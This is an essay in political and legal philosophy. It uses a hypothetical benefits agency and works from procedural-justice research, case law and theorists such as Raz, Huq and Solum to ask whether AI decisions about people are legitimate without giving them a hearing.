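# Whether AI decisions need the voice of those affected to be legitimate, even when outcomes are good

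## What the question asks

Agencies, employers and lenders now use AI systems in decisions about welfare, hiring, credit and criminal risk. The question is whether using such a system to decide about people is legitimate only if they have a say first, even when its decisions are good. Research on procedural justice, the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision as distinct from the fairness of what it decides, bears on this question. Since the 1970s psychologists have found that people tend to judge a decision fairer when they had a chance to speak first, sometimes even when speaking could not change the result. They call this the voice effect.

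The answer depends a good deal on what it means to have a say, to have a right to decide, and to decide well. A hypothetical case helps distinguish these three ideas.

A benefits agency decides 100,000 disability claims a year and refuses 50,000 of them. When caseworkers decide, they refuse 8,000 people who qualify. The agency then brings in an AI system, which also refuses 50,000 claims but refuses only 2,000 people who qualify. The system uses medical and employment records, and claimants cannot add to those records or comment on them before it decides.

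If the caseworkers and the system face the same claims, the system pays 6,000 more people who qualify and, because it still grants 50,000 claims in all, 6,000 fewer people who don't. The example assumes the error figures. A real agency would have to estimate them, and people dispute how well it could do that without hearing from claimants.

### Voice

Voice is a chance for people affected by a decision to present facts or views to whoever makes it. A claimant with chronic pain might want to tell the agency that her last medical examination fell in an unusually good month. Voice in this sense doesn't guarantee her any influence, since the agency may listen carefully and still refuse her claim.

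Having a voice in a decision is different from having a human make it. A human caseworker can refuse a claim on the papers alone, giving the claimant no voice. An AI system could take in a claimant's statement and reach a different result because of it, though whether that amounts to a hearing in any sense worth caring about is a further question. Voice also differs from human oversight, which means a person checking or approving a system's decisions. An official who compares every AI refusal with the file before signing it might catch some of the 2,000 errors without hearing from any claimant. In some of the cases where European data-protection law allows fully automated decisions, it lists separate rights to human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the result.

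Voice also differs from decision control, which is power over the outcome itself, such as a vote, a veto or a right to opt out. A claimant who could insist on a caseworker instead of the AI system would have some decision control even if she never said anything about her health. The term "decision control" comes from the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who contrasted it with process control, or influence over what the decision-maker hears, which is roughly the same as voice. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, uses the two kinds of control to classify familiar procedures. Two people bargaining keep both kinds. In mediation they give up some process control to a third party but can still turn down a settlement. In an idealised adversarial trial, the parties present the evidence and a judge decides. In an idealised autocratic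 system, an inquisitor controls both the evidence and the decision, which leaves the parties in the same position as the claimants in the example.

Process control and decision control can vary independently, so researchers can study them separately. For instance, *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements* (Lind, Lissak and Conlon, 1983) examined process control in procedures with binding results and in procedures with non-binding ones.

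People can also have a say at different stages. A claimant might speak before the decision, or she might challenge a refusal afterwards, which is contestation. Before any claim arrives, the agency might also ask disabled people what the system should treat as an inability to work. This is consultation, which means asking affected people for their views on the rules or aims a system will apply. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) draws a similar distinction. In Ahn's account, a procedure's legitimacy depends partly on whether it reflects the perspectives of those concerned and lets them object, while a structure's legitimacy depends on who sets the system's objectives and which groups have a voice in developing it. An agency could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by running generous appeals under rules it wrote without consulting disabled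 people, or by consulting widely but refusing claims without hearing from the claimants.

### Legitimacy

"Legitimate" is the hardest word in the question because psychologists, lawyers and philosophers use it to mean different things. In *Author's Response*, writing about the United States Supreme Court, Fallon (2020) distinguishes sociological, moral and legal legitimacy. An institution has sociological, or perceived, legitimacy insofar as people believe that it deserves respect and possibly obedience, whether or not they are right. An authority has moral, or normative, legitimacy if it is actually entitled to decide, whatever people believe. Fallon illustrates the difference between the two with the Nazi regime, which may have enjoyed considerable sociological legitimacy in 1930s Germany but had no moral legitimacy.

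Legal legitimacy depends mostly on legal criteria, which are partly independent of morality and popular belief, so it can change when neither of them does. In October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Union's member states had agreed on a negotiating position on amending the General Data Protection Regulation. Amending such a law can change what an agency must legally do before it automates a decision without settling what the agency morally owes the people it decides about.

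The question is about normative legitimacy. Nearly all the psychological evidence is about perceived legitimacy, or people's feeling that they were treated fairly, so anyone who uses it to answer the question also needs an argument linking perceived legitimacy to normative legitimacy.

Normative legitimacy also differs from correctness. On Fallon's account, a morally legitimate judgment deserves respect and typically obedience, even from people who think it mistaken. We need this concept because nobody can expect every ruling to be correct, and a society where people owed respect only to correct rulings would have trouble settling disputes. So the 2,000 wrong refusals do not by themselves make the AI system illegitimate, just as an occasional wrong verdict does not make a court illegitimate.

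The reverse possibility, that an authority might decide correctly but lack the standing to decide, matters more here. Philosophers disagree about the extent to which just institutions can lack legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts John Rawls, for whom just political institutions are necessarily legitimate, with Philip Pettit, for whom a state that imposes a social order in an inappropriate way is illegitimate however just the order may be. Someone who follows Pettit can ask whether refusing people without hearing them is an inappropriate way to run even a very accurate benefits system. Fallon takes a more mixed view, in which democratic process, substantive justice and procedural fairness are each a source of moral legitimacy. On that view, the system's accuracy gives it some legitimacy, and the dispute is over whether it is enough.

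These theories are mostly about the state, which is one reason the example is a public agency. An employer that screens job applicants with AI also has power over people's lives, but anyone who calls its decisions illegitimate must first explain why a standard developed for governments applies to a firm.

### Good outcomes

"Good" can mean at least three things in the example, and the question changes with each of them.

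A good outcome can also mean one that is favourable to the person, in that she gets what she wanted. This has nothing to do with accuracy, and by this measure the AI system brings no overall improvement, since 50,000 people are disappointed either way. The question is then whether somebody who won her claim has any complaint about the way she won it. Few people would press that complaint very hard. But favourability matters to psychologists because people who win tend to be happier with everything, including the procedure. Unless a study separates winning from speaking, researchers can't tell which of the two pleased people.

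Good outcomes can also mean correct decisions in individual cases. The system correctly refuses 48,000 people, against the caseworkers' 42,000. Can someone the agency rightly turned down still complain that it never heard from her? This version isolates voice most cleanly, because nothing she could have said should have changed the result. Any complaint she has must rest on something other than the outcome.

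Finally, it can mean best in aggregate. This is the most that a real agency can offer, since no system gets every case right. The share of refusals that are wrong falls from 16 per cent to 4 per cent, a very large improvement for any bureaucracy. But the 2,000 people the system wrongly refuses may not be among the 8,000 the caseworkers would have wrongly refused. If the two groups don't overlap, the change spares 8,000 people a wrongful refusal but denies 2,000 others a benefit the caseworkers would have granted. The question is then whether the agency can justify itself to one of those 2,000 by pointing to the total, when she might have corrected the error if anyone had asked her.

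An argument that works for one of these meanings can fail for another. For example, a hearing would have made no difference to a correctly refused claimant, provided the agency heard her competently, but it may well have made a difference to a wrongly refused one. The agency can't tell the two claimants apart before a hearing.

### How psychologists came to study voice

Thibaut and Walker opened the field with *Procedural Justice: A Psychological Analysis* (1975), which reports laboratory experiments comparing two ways of running a hearing. In an adversarial hearing, as in English and American courts, each side presents its case to a neutral decision-maker. In an inquisitorial hearing, the decision-maker or their investigator gathers the evidence.

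In their 1977 review of the book, Diamond and Zeisel describe an experiment in which participants took part in a hypothetical case of illegal business espionage. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty, led others to believe they were innocent and told the rest nothing either way. They then tried each participant under one of the two procedures and found them guilty or not guilty. Both participants and observers preferred the adversarial hearing. In a further study, students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial way of presenting evidence, although French and German courts do not use it. Thibaut and Walker also examined which features people liked. Participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer was on the client's side and when the client chose the lawyer. Only having two lawyers made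 a difference to observers.

Thibaut and Walker studied which kind of hearing led to better decisions as well as which felt fairer, and the results on decision quality were mixed. In one experiment, some of the decision-makers first read a series of cases that mostly involved unlawful conduct, to bias them towards guilt. All of them then received fifty statements about a new case, half favouring each side, from either one presenter or two opposed ones. The earlier cases swayed their verdicts more when a single presenter supplied all the facts. Letting the parties speak therefore seems to have reduced the effect of prior bias, but MacCoun notes that the adversarial format also gave decision-makers a more skewed selection of the available facts than the inquisitorial one did.

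Diamond and Zeisel admired the experiments but doubted Thibaut and Walker's conclusion that Anglo-American procedure is superior. They objected that European trials are basically adversarial too, with lawyers on both sides suggesting most of the evidence. The laboratory version of European procedure sometimes came close to parody, with a judge who learned things only by questioning the parties and stopped when he thought he had heard enough. This seems right as a criticism of conclusions about French or German courts. But the same point makes the experiments more relevant to the benefits example, because the agency's AI system is more extreme than the parody and never questions the claimants. Thibaut and Walker listed disputed federal disability benefits among the areas where their findings would support adversarial proceedings.

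They did not think the parties should control the evidence in every dispute, though. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, summarises their later 1978 article, which distinguished conflicts about what is true from conflicts over how to divide something justly between competing interests. They recommended inquisitorial procedures for purely scientific disputes and adversarial ones for legal cases. A disability claim does not fit neatly into either category. Whether someone can stand for six hours is a question of fact, but how much incapacity should qualify a person for public support is a question of what people owe one another. MacCoun also doubts that disputes can be divided so neatly in practice.

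### Two accounts of why voice matters to people

Thibaut and Walker explained their results by proposing that people value voice because they expect it to improve their outcome, a view now known as the instrumental account. On this view, when people have to hand the decision to somebody else, control over the evidence is the next best way to influence it. If this account is complete, voice should lose its appeal once people know that it can't affect the result, and people would have little reason to want a voice if they trusted an AI system to get their case right without them.

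In 1988 Allan Lind and Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation, the group-value account, on which people value voice because it shows that they are full members of the group. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) write in *Procedural Context and Culture* that people look to procedures for information about their social identity, and that a fair procedure reassures them that the group will not exclude them or give them second-class status. Tyler and Lind later named three things that people look for in an authority: benevolence, meaning that it is willing to consider their needs and is trying to be fair; recognition of their status through dignified and respectful treatment; and neutrality, meaning that it bases decisions on a full and accurate assessment of the facts. On this account, voice matters largely because it affects how people judge an authority on these three points. Voice could therefore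 keep much of its value even when it does not change the decision, so long as people take the invitation to speak as a sign of respect. It is unclear whether they would take an invitation from a computer program that way.

The two accounts can both be partly true, and experiments can help weigh them. But both explain what people want, and that alone doesn't determine what an agency must provide.

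There are three broad answers to that last question. The first is that good outcomes are enough, so an AI system that decides claims better than the alternatives may decide them, and voice matters only where it improves the decisions. The second is that the agency owes people a hearing, and wrongs a claimant by refusing her without one, even if the refusal is correct. The third is that the agency can't know whether outcomes are good without hearing from claimants, because it has no other reliable way to tell whether it wrongly refused 2,000 of them or 8,000, or whether its rules pick out the right people.

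## The view that good outcomes are enough

The case for judging an authority by its results is based on the harm that bad decisions do to people. If the benefits agency rejects the AI system because it gives applicants no chance to speak, the agency will go on wrongly refusing 8,000 people a year instead of 2,000. Someone would have to explain to the other 6,000 why a chance to speak mattered more than the money they needed to live on.

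### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave this view its best-known form, which he called the service conception of authority. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to somebody else's. His main answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by trying to follow its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. For example, a junior doctor already has reason to avoid overdosing her patients. If she would give fewer overdoses by following the hospital pharmacist's limits than by working out each dose herself, she should follow the limits, whether or not the pharmacist asked for her opinion.

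Raz adds a second condition, that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. An excellent record doesn't give a matchmaker authority over whom anyone marries. Neither condition requires hearing from the people affected. Raz acknowledges that many people found his account implausible, and that it "may well appear to be too thin".

The thesis applies well to the agency's caseworkers. They have good reason to pay people who qualify and refuse people who don't, and they would do this better by deferring to the system.

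Claimants are a harder case, because a refusal doesn't direct a claimant to do anything she already had reason to do, except perhaps to leave the money for people who qualify. Raz's test also applies person by person, so an authority can be legitimate over a novice but not over an expert. A woman who can't stand for more than ten minutes knows this better than anyone could learn from her employment records, and the system's low overall error rate doesn't show that she should trust its verdict over her own experience. A defender of Raz could reply that claimants are biased and that no benefits scheme could survive if everyone judged their own claim. That's true, but it shows only that claimants need a neutral decision-maker and leaves open whether that decision-maker may ignore them.

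The political philosopher Richard Arneson takes a similar view of democracy. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, Arneson (2003) agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic. But he thinks democracy is legitimate, when it is, because over time it has better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2009) opens with a line from a play by Bertolt Brecht, "things belong to people who are good for them", which is close to Arneson's view of political power.

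Someone could accept everything Arneson holds about voting and still think that the agency owes a claimant a hearing. Even if people have no claim to a vote apart from the good that voting does, I don't think it follows that they have no such claim to a chance to speak. A vote is a small share of power over other people, who can fairly ask what good it does them, whereas a claimant who describes her back pain has no power over anybody.

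Arneson's comparison also covers how an institution works over time, so a single year's error figures are not enough. A defender of the AI system has to consider whether the agency would notice the system getting worse if claimants had no way to complain.

Even if the agency should use the system, it takes a further argument to show that claimants should accept its refusals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy makes a similar point about governments, noting that a person can think democracy is better than the alternatives and still deny that anyone has a duty to obey its decisions. Likewise, the AI system might be the best one available, and a wrongly refused claimant might still have no duty to accept the result.

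### What a hearing is worth

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide when a further procedural safeguard is worth having. George Eldridge was receiving federal disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain when the government told him they would end. He could have a hearing afterwards, with full back payment if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to two.

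Under the test, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk that existing procedures will wrongly take it away, and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of an extra safeguard. It also considers how much the safeguard would probably reduce the risk of error.

The agency can apply the same reasoning to its refusals, although Eldridge was losing a benefit he already had and the claimants in the example are applying for one. Suppose the agency holds a $300 hearing for each of its 50,000 refusals, and the hearings correct half of the wrongful ones. The hearings would then cost $15 million in total. They would correct 4,000 errors at $3,750 each if caseworkers make the decisions, but only 1,000 errors at $15,000 each if the AI system does.

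In general, the cost of correcting an error is the cost of a hearing divided by the share of refusals that are wrong and by the share of those errors that hearings catch:

$300 ÷ (0.16 × 0.5) = $3,750 for the caseworkers

$300 ÷ (0.04 × 0.5) = $15,000 for the AI system

If the agency values preventing a wrongful refusal at $10,000, it should hold hearings when caseworkers decide and drop them when the system decides. So the instrumental case for voice weakens as decisions become more accurate.

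Hearings might catch far more than half of the system's remaining errors if those errors come from facts missing from the records, which claimants could supply. But even if hearings caught all 2,000 errors, each correction would cost $7,500, twice the figure for the caseworkers.

Even an accurate system may need hearings if a wrongful refusal does enough harm. Six years before Eldridge's case, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments. It quoted a lower court's view that stopping payments without a hearing, in the face of "brutal need", was unconscionable unless overwhelming considerations justified it. If a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction, it may be worth spending $15,000 to prevent it.

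The agency could also hold hearings only where mistakes are likely. The system might be able to pick out 10,000 borderline refusals that include 1,500 of its 2,000 errors. Hearings for this group would cost $3 million and correct 750 errors, or $4,000 per correction. The 500 wrongly refused claimants outside the group would get no hearing, which is acceptable on the instrumental view if the money does more good elsewhere.

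The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained soon after the ruling that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. This seems a fair criticism of the test, but the Court applied the test less strictly than the arithmetic suggests. Eldridge had already been able to answer the agency's tentative finding in writing, and the Court assumed he would get some kind of hearing before he lost his benefits for good. It weighed when the hearing should happen and what form it should take. The claimants in the example get less than Eldridge did, because they have no chance to comment before the system decides.

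### Judging the decision and not the judge

The law professor Eugene Volokh goes further and applies the instrumental view to judges. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that we should evaluate an AI judge by its output and ignore its method. He proposes a test in which a program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same tasks, and a panel of experts scores the results without knowing who produced which. He considers the program good enough to replace a human if it does at least as well as the average performer. Volokh values a judge's oath and integrity, but only as means to fair, sound and efficient results.

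For questions of law, the panel would judge opinions by how persuasive it finds them. Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness because people disagree about what is correct and often think more than one answer is defensible. His test for questions of fact is closer to what a benefits agency needs. He would use cases where the organisers know the truth and count how often each contestant finds it.

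Volokh wrote this as a thought experiment about a program that might never exist. *“Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes judges who already use language models. The English judge Colin Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he knew well and put the answer in his judgment, and the American judge Kevin Newsom has consulted language models about the meaning of key terms in at least two opinions. Both men still decided their own cases, so their use of these models falls short of what Volokh imagines.

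Volokh's proposal leaves some room for voice. In his test of fact-finding, the contestants receive recordings of live testimony as well as documents, so an AI judge that passes has heard from witnesses. He doubts that it would need lawyers' arguments, because it could read the evidence and the law for itself. But he leaves open whether litigants have a right to present their arguments even if doing so doesn't help them. If they do, an AI judge would have to be able to take those arguments into account.

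He also warns that if a single program decided most of the cases in a jurisdiction, a person who hacked it or found a flaw in it would gain much more than someone who bribed one human judge. An average error rate can hide this risk, but an instrumentalist about the benefits system should count it too.

### A right to a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), law professor Aziz Huq considers whether people should be able to insist that a human decide their case. He examines arguments from accuracy, from people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, from the quality of the state's reasoning, and from wider effects on society, and finds that none of them supports a general right. He would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which means at least that the tool doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards. He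 would also like it to reflect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the details for later work.

Much of Huq's argument concerns Catherine Taylor, whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious official investigated. Huq warns that if people like her can appeal to a human, people whom the machine correctly refused will appeal too, and some of them will win. He calls those who were correctly refused the Elizabeth Taylors. Since wealth and education probably affect who appeals, the people who benefit may not be the ones whom the machine wronged. Huq's essay for Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* (2021), gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades that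 their children deserved.

Huq's point considerably weakens the case for hearings in the benefits system. The system correctly refuses 48,000 people, and hearings reverse 1,000 wrong refusals. If the hearings also overturn just over 2 per cent of the correct refusals, they create as many errors as they fix. Under the caseworkers, who correctly refuse 42,000 people, hearings could overturn more than 9 per cent of the correct refusals before they created as many errors as they fixed. Huq would rather improve the machine's data than correct its errors one person at a time.

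He also has evidence that human involvement can make decisions worse. After the Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled. Studies found that probation officers made risk predictions less accurate when they overrode an actuarial tool. In 2018, community pressure led Flint, Michigan, to abandon an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and return to human judgment, which found far fewer.

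Most of this is evidence against human discretion, though, and has little bearing on voice. Defendants could address the court at sentencing both before and after 2005, but how far the judge could depart from the guidelines changed. Flint is more relevant, because the public's influence there seems to have made the results worse. But residents were pressing the city to change its method, which is closer to decision control than to giving evidence about their own pipes.

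Huq writes that he isn't convinced by the claim that the state's moral legitimacy depends on people taking part personally in legal processes. But he isn't sure he has a complete response to it, since he offers no full theory of legitimacy.

### The ruler who never listens

A wise, kind and very well-informed ruler might make better laws than any parliament would, yet never ask anybody what they think. Most people feel that something is missing from her right to rule, even if they can't say what she has got wrong.

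Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003), argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, because a rational and expert dictator could satisfy it. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this objection more powerful than the complaint that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may command. Raz does limit the content of commands, but he seems to set no limit on how someone may come to issue them.

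An instrumentalist can reply that no such ruler could exist, because someone who never listened would soon stop being well informed. This is plausible and a good reason to distrust actual dictators, but it doesn't explain why the imaginary ruler still seems objectionable when we stipulate that she stays wise. Raz could appeal to his second condition and hold that governing ourselves is more important than being governed well, but he would then be conceding that outcomes aren't always enough.

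The problem with the ruler's position may not be a lack of voice for her subjects, however. Suppose she starts holding an audience every morning, listens carefully to everyone who comes and then decides alone as before. She has become a better ruler, but many people would still deny that she has a right to rule, because nobody chose her and nobody can remove her. Their objection is mainly about decision control. The benefits agency can avoid that objection because it answers to an elected legislature, yet still refuse to hear claimants. Whether it wrongs claimants by rejecting them without a hearing is a separate question, and people who think it does usually appeal to the respect it owes them.

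### Good by whose standard?

The instrumental view also needs an account of what a good outcome is, and people reasonably disagree about that. In the example, a refusal is wrong when the person qualifies, but somebody had to decide what it takes to qualify. Someone who can work three days a week but can't predict which three might or might not count as able to work. People also disagree about how many undeserving claimants the agency should pay to avoid refusing one who is deserving, and a small change in that ratio could change which system produces better outcomes.

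Greater accuracy can't resolve all of these disagreements. Huq notes that an agency can't equalise all the usual measures of false positives across social groups at once, so evening out one makes another unequal. He treats this as a question of equity and thinks machines shouldn't settle ethical questions. Volokh would let the panel's agreement stand in for correctness. But retired judges can find an opinion persuasive without it being correct, and disabled claimants might have chosen a different panel.

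I think this objection succeeds against anyone who infers legitimacy from an error rate, but it gives less support to a hearing for every claimant. If the problem is that people disagree about the standard, the natural remedy is to let them influence it, through elections or consultation, before the agency applies it. The agency could then still decide individual claims from written evidence, without hearings. Setting the standard and applying it do overlap, since deciding whether someone's unpredictable pain makes her unable to work partly settles what "unable to work" means. But a claimant who gets ten minutes to describe her pain has very little influence over the rule. Agreeing on a standard also doesn't show that anyone can measure how well a system meets it, which some critics think is impossible without hearing from claimants.

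### Lotteries and exams

People already accept some important decisions made without hearing from them individually. A popular school may fill its last places by lottery, and examiners often mark exams without knowing who wrote them. Legislatures change the rights of millions without giving each person a hearing, though most of them can vote. So some decisions can be legitimate even if the people affected have no say in their own case.

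But these practices don't show that good outcomes are enough either. A lottery isn't designed to give the place to the child who would benefit most. Parents accept it because the procedure gives every child the same chance. They have nothing useful to tell the person drawing the names, because a lottery is meant to ignore facts about the applicants.

Anonymous marking looks more like the benefits system, since an examiner is trying to get the right answer about each person. But the candidate writes her own exam script for the examiner to read, so she can still show what she knows, even though anonymity prevents her from mentioning her charm or her father's donation to the college. The agency's AI system is more like an examiner who grades students on their attendance and library records without ever setting them an exam.

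## The view that people are owed a hearing

A student whose school grades her from attendance records may object even if an exam would have given her the same grade. Many lawyers and philosophers think such objections are sound, and that a benefits agency would wrong a claimant by refusing her without a hearing even if she didn't qualify. But they give different reasons. Some of these support giving the claimant a hearing of her own, while others support giving her and her fellow citizens a say over the rules. They also disagree about whether the problem is the machine itself or only the people who put it in charge.

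### Persons and things

The American constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe wrote that to be a person and not a thing "is at least to be consulted about what is done with one". Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, quotes this line in a defence of the right to take part in legal proceedings. On Tribe's view, consulting people has value in itself, so an agency that never consults a claimant treats her as a thing, even if it decides her case accurately.

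In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, Mashaw faulted the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test for neglecting the values that due process serves. He set out his own account of those values in a later book, *Due Process in the Administrative State*. According to Cass's (1986) review of the same title, Mashaw held that due process protects the conditions people need for moral agency and self-respect. Above all, on this account, the state must not subject anyone to another person's will, which it can avoid by getting people's consent or by governing them through general, impersonal rules.

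Mashaw derived four types of process from this idea, each with its own test. Negotiation needs actual consent, and voting needs a chance to take part. Bureaucratic administration needs rational and efficient decisions, and adjudication, in which somebody hears a case and rules on it, needs fairness. He thought administration suited disputes about facts and adjudication suited conflicts between values.

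The appeal to dignity helps claimants less than one might expect. Mashaw's scheme seems to let the agency decide by administration, without a hearing, whether a woman can stand for six hours. An AI system that applies published rules to everyone may even protect her from another person's will better than a caseworker with wide discretion would. Mashaw conceded that the line between administration and adjudication is artificial, and Cass doubts that judges could use it to tell which process a decision calls for. Mashaw also accepted that majority rule is one way of respecting people, so dignity alone does not settle whether a claimant should get a hearing or a vote.

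The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron ties dignity more closely to hearings. In *How Law Protects Dignity* (2012), he contrasts applying a legal norm to a human being with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house. A human being has a point of view, and respecting her means treating her as one of the "beings capable of explaining themselves". A vote can't treat her this way, because it gives her no chance to explain her own case.

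In *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court relied on Waldron's argument. The Parole Board, which assesses whether prisoners are safe to release, had decided against three men from written documents alone and refused them oral hearings. One of them, James Reilly, had a prison record that included an attempted assault on staff and possession of unauthorised articles. His solicitors replied that the assault consisted of flicking a sock towards an officer and that the articles came from the tuck shop.

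Lower courts had asked mainly whether a hearing would help the Board to decide. The UK Supreme Court agreed that hearings tend to improve decisions but gave two further reasons for them. Hearings help keep officials' actions within the law, and justice requires a procedure that respects people whose rights a decision significantly affects, by letting them take part if they have something relevant to say. Lord Reed, who wrote the judgment, distinguished this respect from how people feel. An earlier judge had said that hearings avoid a sense of injustice, but Lord Reed preferred to start with the reason people have that sense.

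He illustrated the point with an old judicial remark that even God did not sentence Adam before calling on him to make his defence. God is omniscient, so he can't have needed Adam's evidence. The example is about as close as case law comes to the benefits system with its last 2,000 errors removed. But it is a story, and it gives no argument that Adam was owed a hearing for someone who doubts that he was.

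Under the ruling, a prisoner who wants an oral hearing doesn't have to show that the decision on the papers was wrong or that he is likely to win. The Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013) tells Board members that fairness may now require a hearing even where settling a disputed fact would have no material effect on the outcome. Reilly got his hearing in 2011, during the litigation, and the Board refused him again, but if the court is right about respect, the hearing was still worth holding.

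The right that follows from *Osborn* belongs to the individual, who can waive it. Some claimants would much rather not describe their illness to a stranger, and Mashaw counted privacy as well as participation among the values that make up dignity. The right covers only people with something relevant to say, and it doesn't always require a meeting. *Osborn* concerned prisoners seeking release or a move to less secure conditions. For many disability claims, a written statement that the agency actually considers might be enough.

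It is harder to say whether a machine could do the considering. Waldron writes of attending to a point of view, and perhaps only something with its own point of view can do that. If so, the AI system couldn't give anyone a hearing, even if it read her statement and changed its decision as a result, and its authority would be objectionable in itself. But one could also hold that the agency owes the respect and can show it by building a system that takes her explanation into account. Large organisations already work somewhat like this, since a letter to one may pass through several clerks who take no interest in the writer. *Osborn* doesn't settle the matter, because replacing the Board with software was not at issue in the case.

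### Respecting people by getting it right

An instrumentalist can reply that the agency respects a claimant by taking care to decide her case correctly. The legal scholar Robert Bone, whom Solum quotes, thinks good enough outcomes should satisfy the demands of dignity in most situations. This reply has some merit, since a caseworker who listens kindly and then wrongly refuses a woman the money she lives on hasn't obviously shown her more respect than a system that pays her.

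Redish and Marshall (1986), in *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process*, give a more detailed version of the reply. They argue that nearly all the dignitary values Mashaw had listed, including equality, rationality and participation, are really concerns about accuracy. To test participation, they imagine an official who announces that his mind is made up. Speaking to him might relieve some frustration, but it is hard to believe that the Constitution requires a meeting for that. It would be worse if the speaker didn't know that he had already decided, because she would wrongly think she was influencing him.

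They allow one possible exception, which they call revelation, where the authority tells a person why it acted. Reasons can help her plan, campaign or understand herself, even if nothing she does will change the decision. But revelation only requires the authority to explain its decision, not to hold a hearing.

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow adds that people who win seldom complain that they never had their day in court. Solum answers with the case of a professor whose colleagues shut her out of a meeting for no good reason. She likes what they decided, and her afternoon was more enjoyable than it would have been at the meeting. He thinks she has still suffered an injustice and needn't treat the decision as authoritative.

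Solum also finds a gap in the argument from the official with a closed mind. It shows that a hearing is worthless if it can't affect the result, but not that the whole worth of a hearing lies in better results. He calls the first relation dependence and the second reduction, and he accepts only dependence. A vote that nobody counts is worthless, for example, but few people think that the right to vote matters only because it improves who gets elected.

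One of Redish and Marshall's own examples also counts against the reply. Suppose a court lets a white litigant's friends sit at the front and makes a Black litigant's friends sit at the back. This probably won't affect the verdict, but it is plainly an affront. Redish and Marshall attribute the objection to a general concern for equality that isn't specific to legal procedure. That may be the right label, but the example still shows that an authority can wrong somebody while deciding a case correctly.

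So the reply fails as a general claim about respect. But the defender of hearings still has to show that denying someone a hearing is a wrong of this sort. Ronald Dworkin distinguished bare harm, such as frustration or pain, from the moral harm of suffering an injustice. He accepted that faceless decisions hurt people, but objected that those who talk of treating them "as people rather than things" state a conclusion without arguing for it. The courtroom insults the Black litigant because it treats the white litigant better, whereas the agency gives none of its 100,000 claimants a hearing. Solum largely agrees with Dworkin. Shutting someone out of a meeting insults her if she was entitled to attend, so the insult can't be the source of the entitlement.

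### Accepting a wrong decision

Solum looks for the basis of that entitlement in the fact that legal decisions bind people even when they are wrong. No procedure is perfect, and some errors will become final even with appeals. He therefore asks how someone can regard herself as obliged to comply with a judgment she believes, or even knows, is mistaken. He calls this the hard question of procedural justice.

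A procedure's general accuracy doesn't justify a decision to someone whose case was decided wrongly. Her satisfaction wouldn't justify it either, since people can feel satisfied with a procedure that has no right to bind them. But it matters a great deal whether she could take part. If the tribunal shut her out, she can always object that it missed a fact or an argument through no fault of hers. If she could have raised the point and chose not to, she can't reasonably make that objection. By taking part, or by deciding not to, she comes to share responsibility for the proceeding.

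From this he derives the participatory legitimacy thesis, which holds that a judicial proceeding can be a legitimate source of authority only if those it will bind have a right to participate. It also holds that the value of this right is not reducible to better outcomes or people's satisfaction. Participation here means being able to observe, argue, present evidence and learn the reasons for the decision. Without this right, the result is illegitimate even if it is correct, the procedure is generally reliable, and participation would have changed nothing.

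Solum developed the thesis for civil courts, but it applies fairly easily to the agency. The agency expects a claimant it refuses to treat the decision as settled and live without the money, even though the refusal doesn't order her to do anything. Each of the 2,000 people whom the system wrongly refuses can say that it decided her case without the information she would have given.

The thesis requires only that people have the option of a hearing before a decision becomes final. The agency could therefore let the AI system make provisional decisions from the records and then hear anyone who disputed a refusal. If 10,000 of the 50,000 refused claimants asked for a $300 hearing, the agency would spend no more than it would on hearing the borderline cases, but the claimants would choose which cases it heard. The 500 wrongly refused people outside the borderline group could ask for a hearing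 too. A claimant's silence would count as a waiver only if the claimant knew that they could ask.

Now suppose the system improves until only five of its 50,000 refusals are wrong. Even if just 2,000 people ask for hearings, and those hearings reveal all five errors, each correction costs $120,000. An instrumentalist would probably stop holding hearings well before this point. Solum's argument doesn't depend on the number of errors, because each of the five is in the same position as each of the 2,000 was. He gives participation strict priority over accuracy, so the agency couldn't drop the hearings to save money or to avoid the new errors they would introduce.

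The instrumentalist could answer the five that they all had reason to prefer the system before anyone knew whose claims it would get wrong. Even the version with 2,000 errors cut a qualifying claimant's risk of wrongful refusal by three-quarters, as far as she could tell in advance, and the improved version has almost removed it. Solum anticipates an argument like this and makes two replies. First, a claimant may belong to a group for which the procedure works unusually badly, such as people whose pain comes and goes, so the general improvement would not have persuaded her to agree. Second, even if the procedure did improve her chances, she might have insisted on a right to participate as well as on accuracy.

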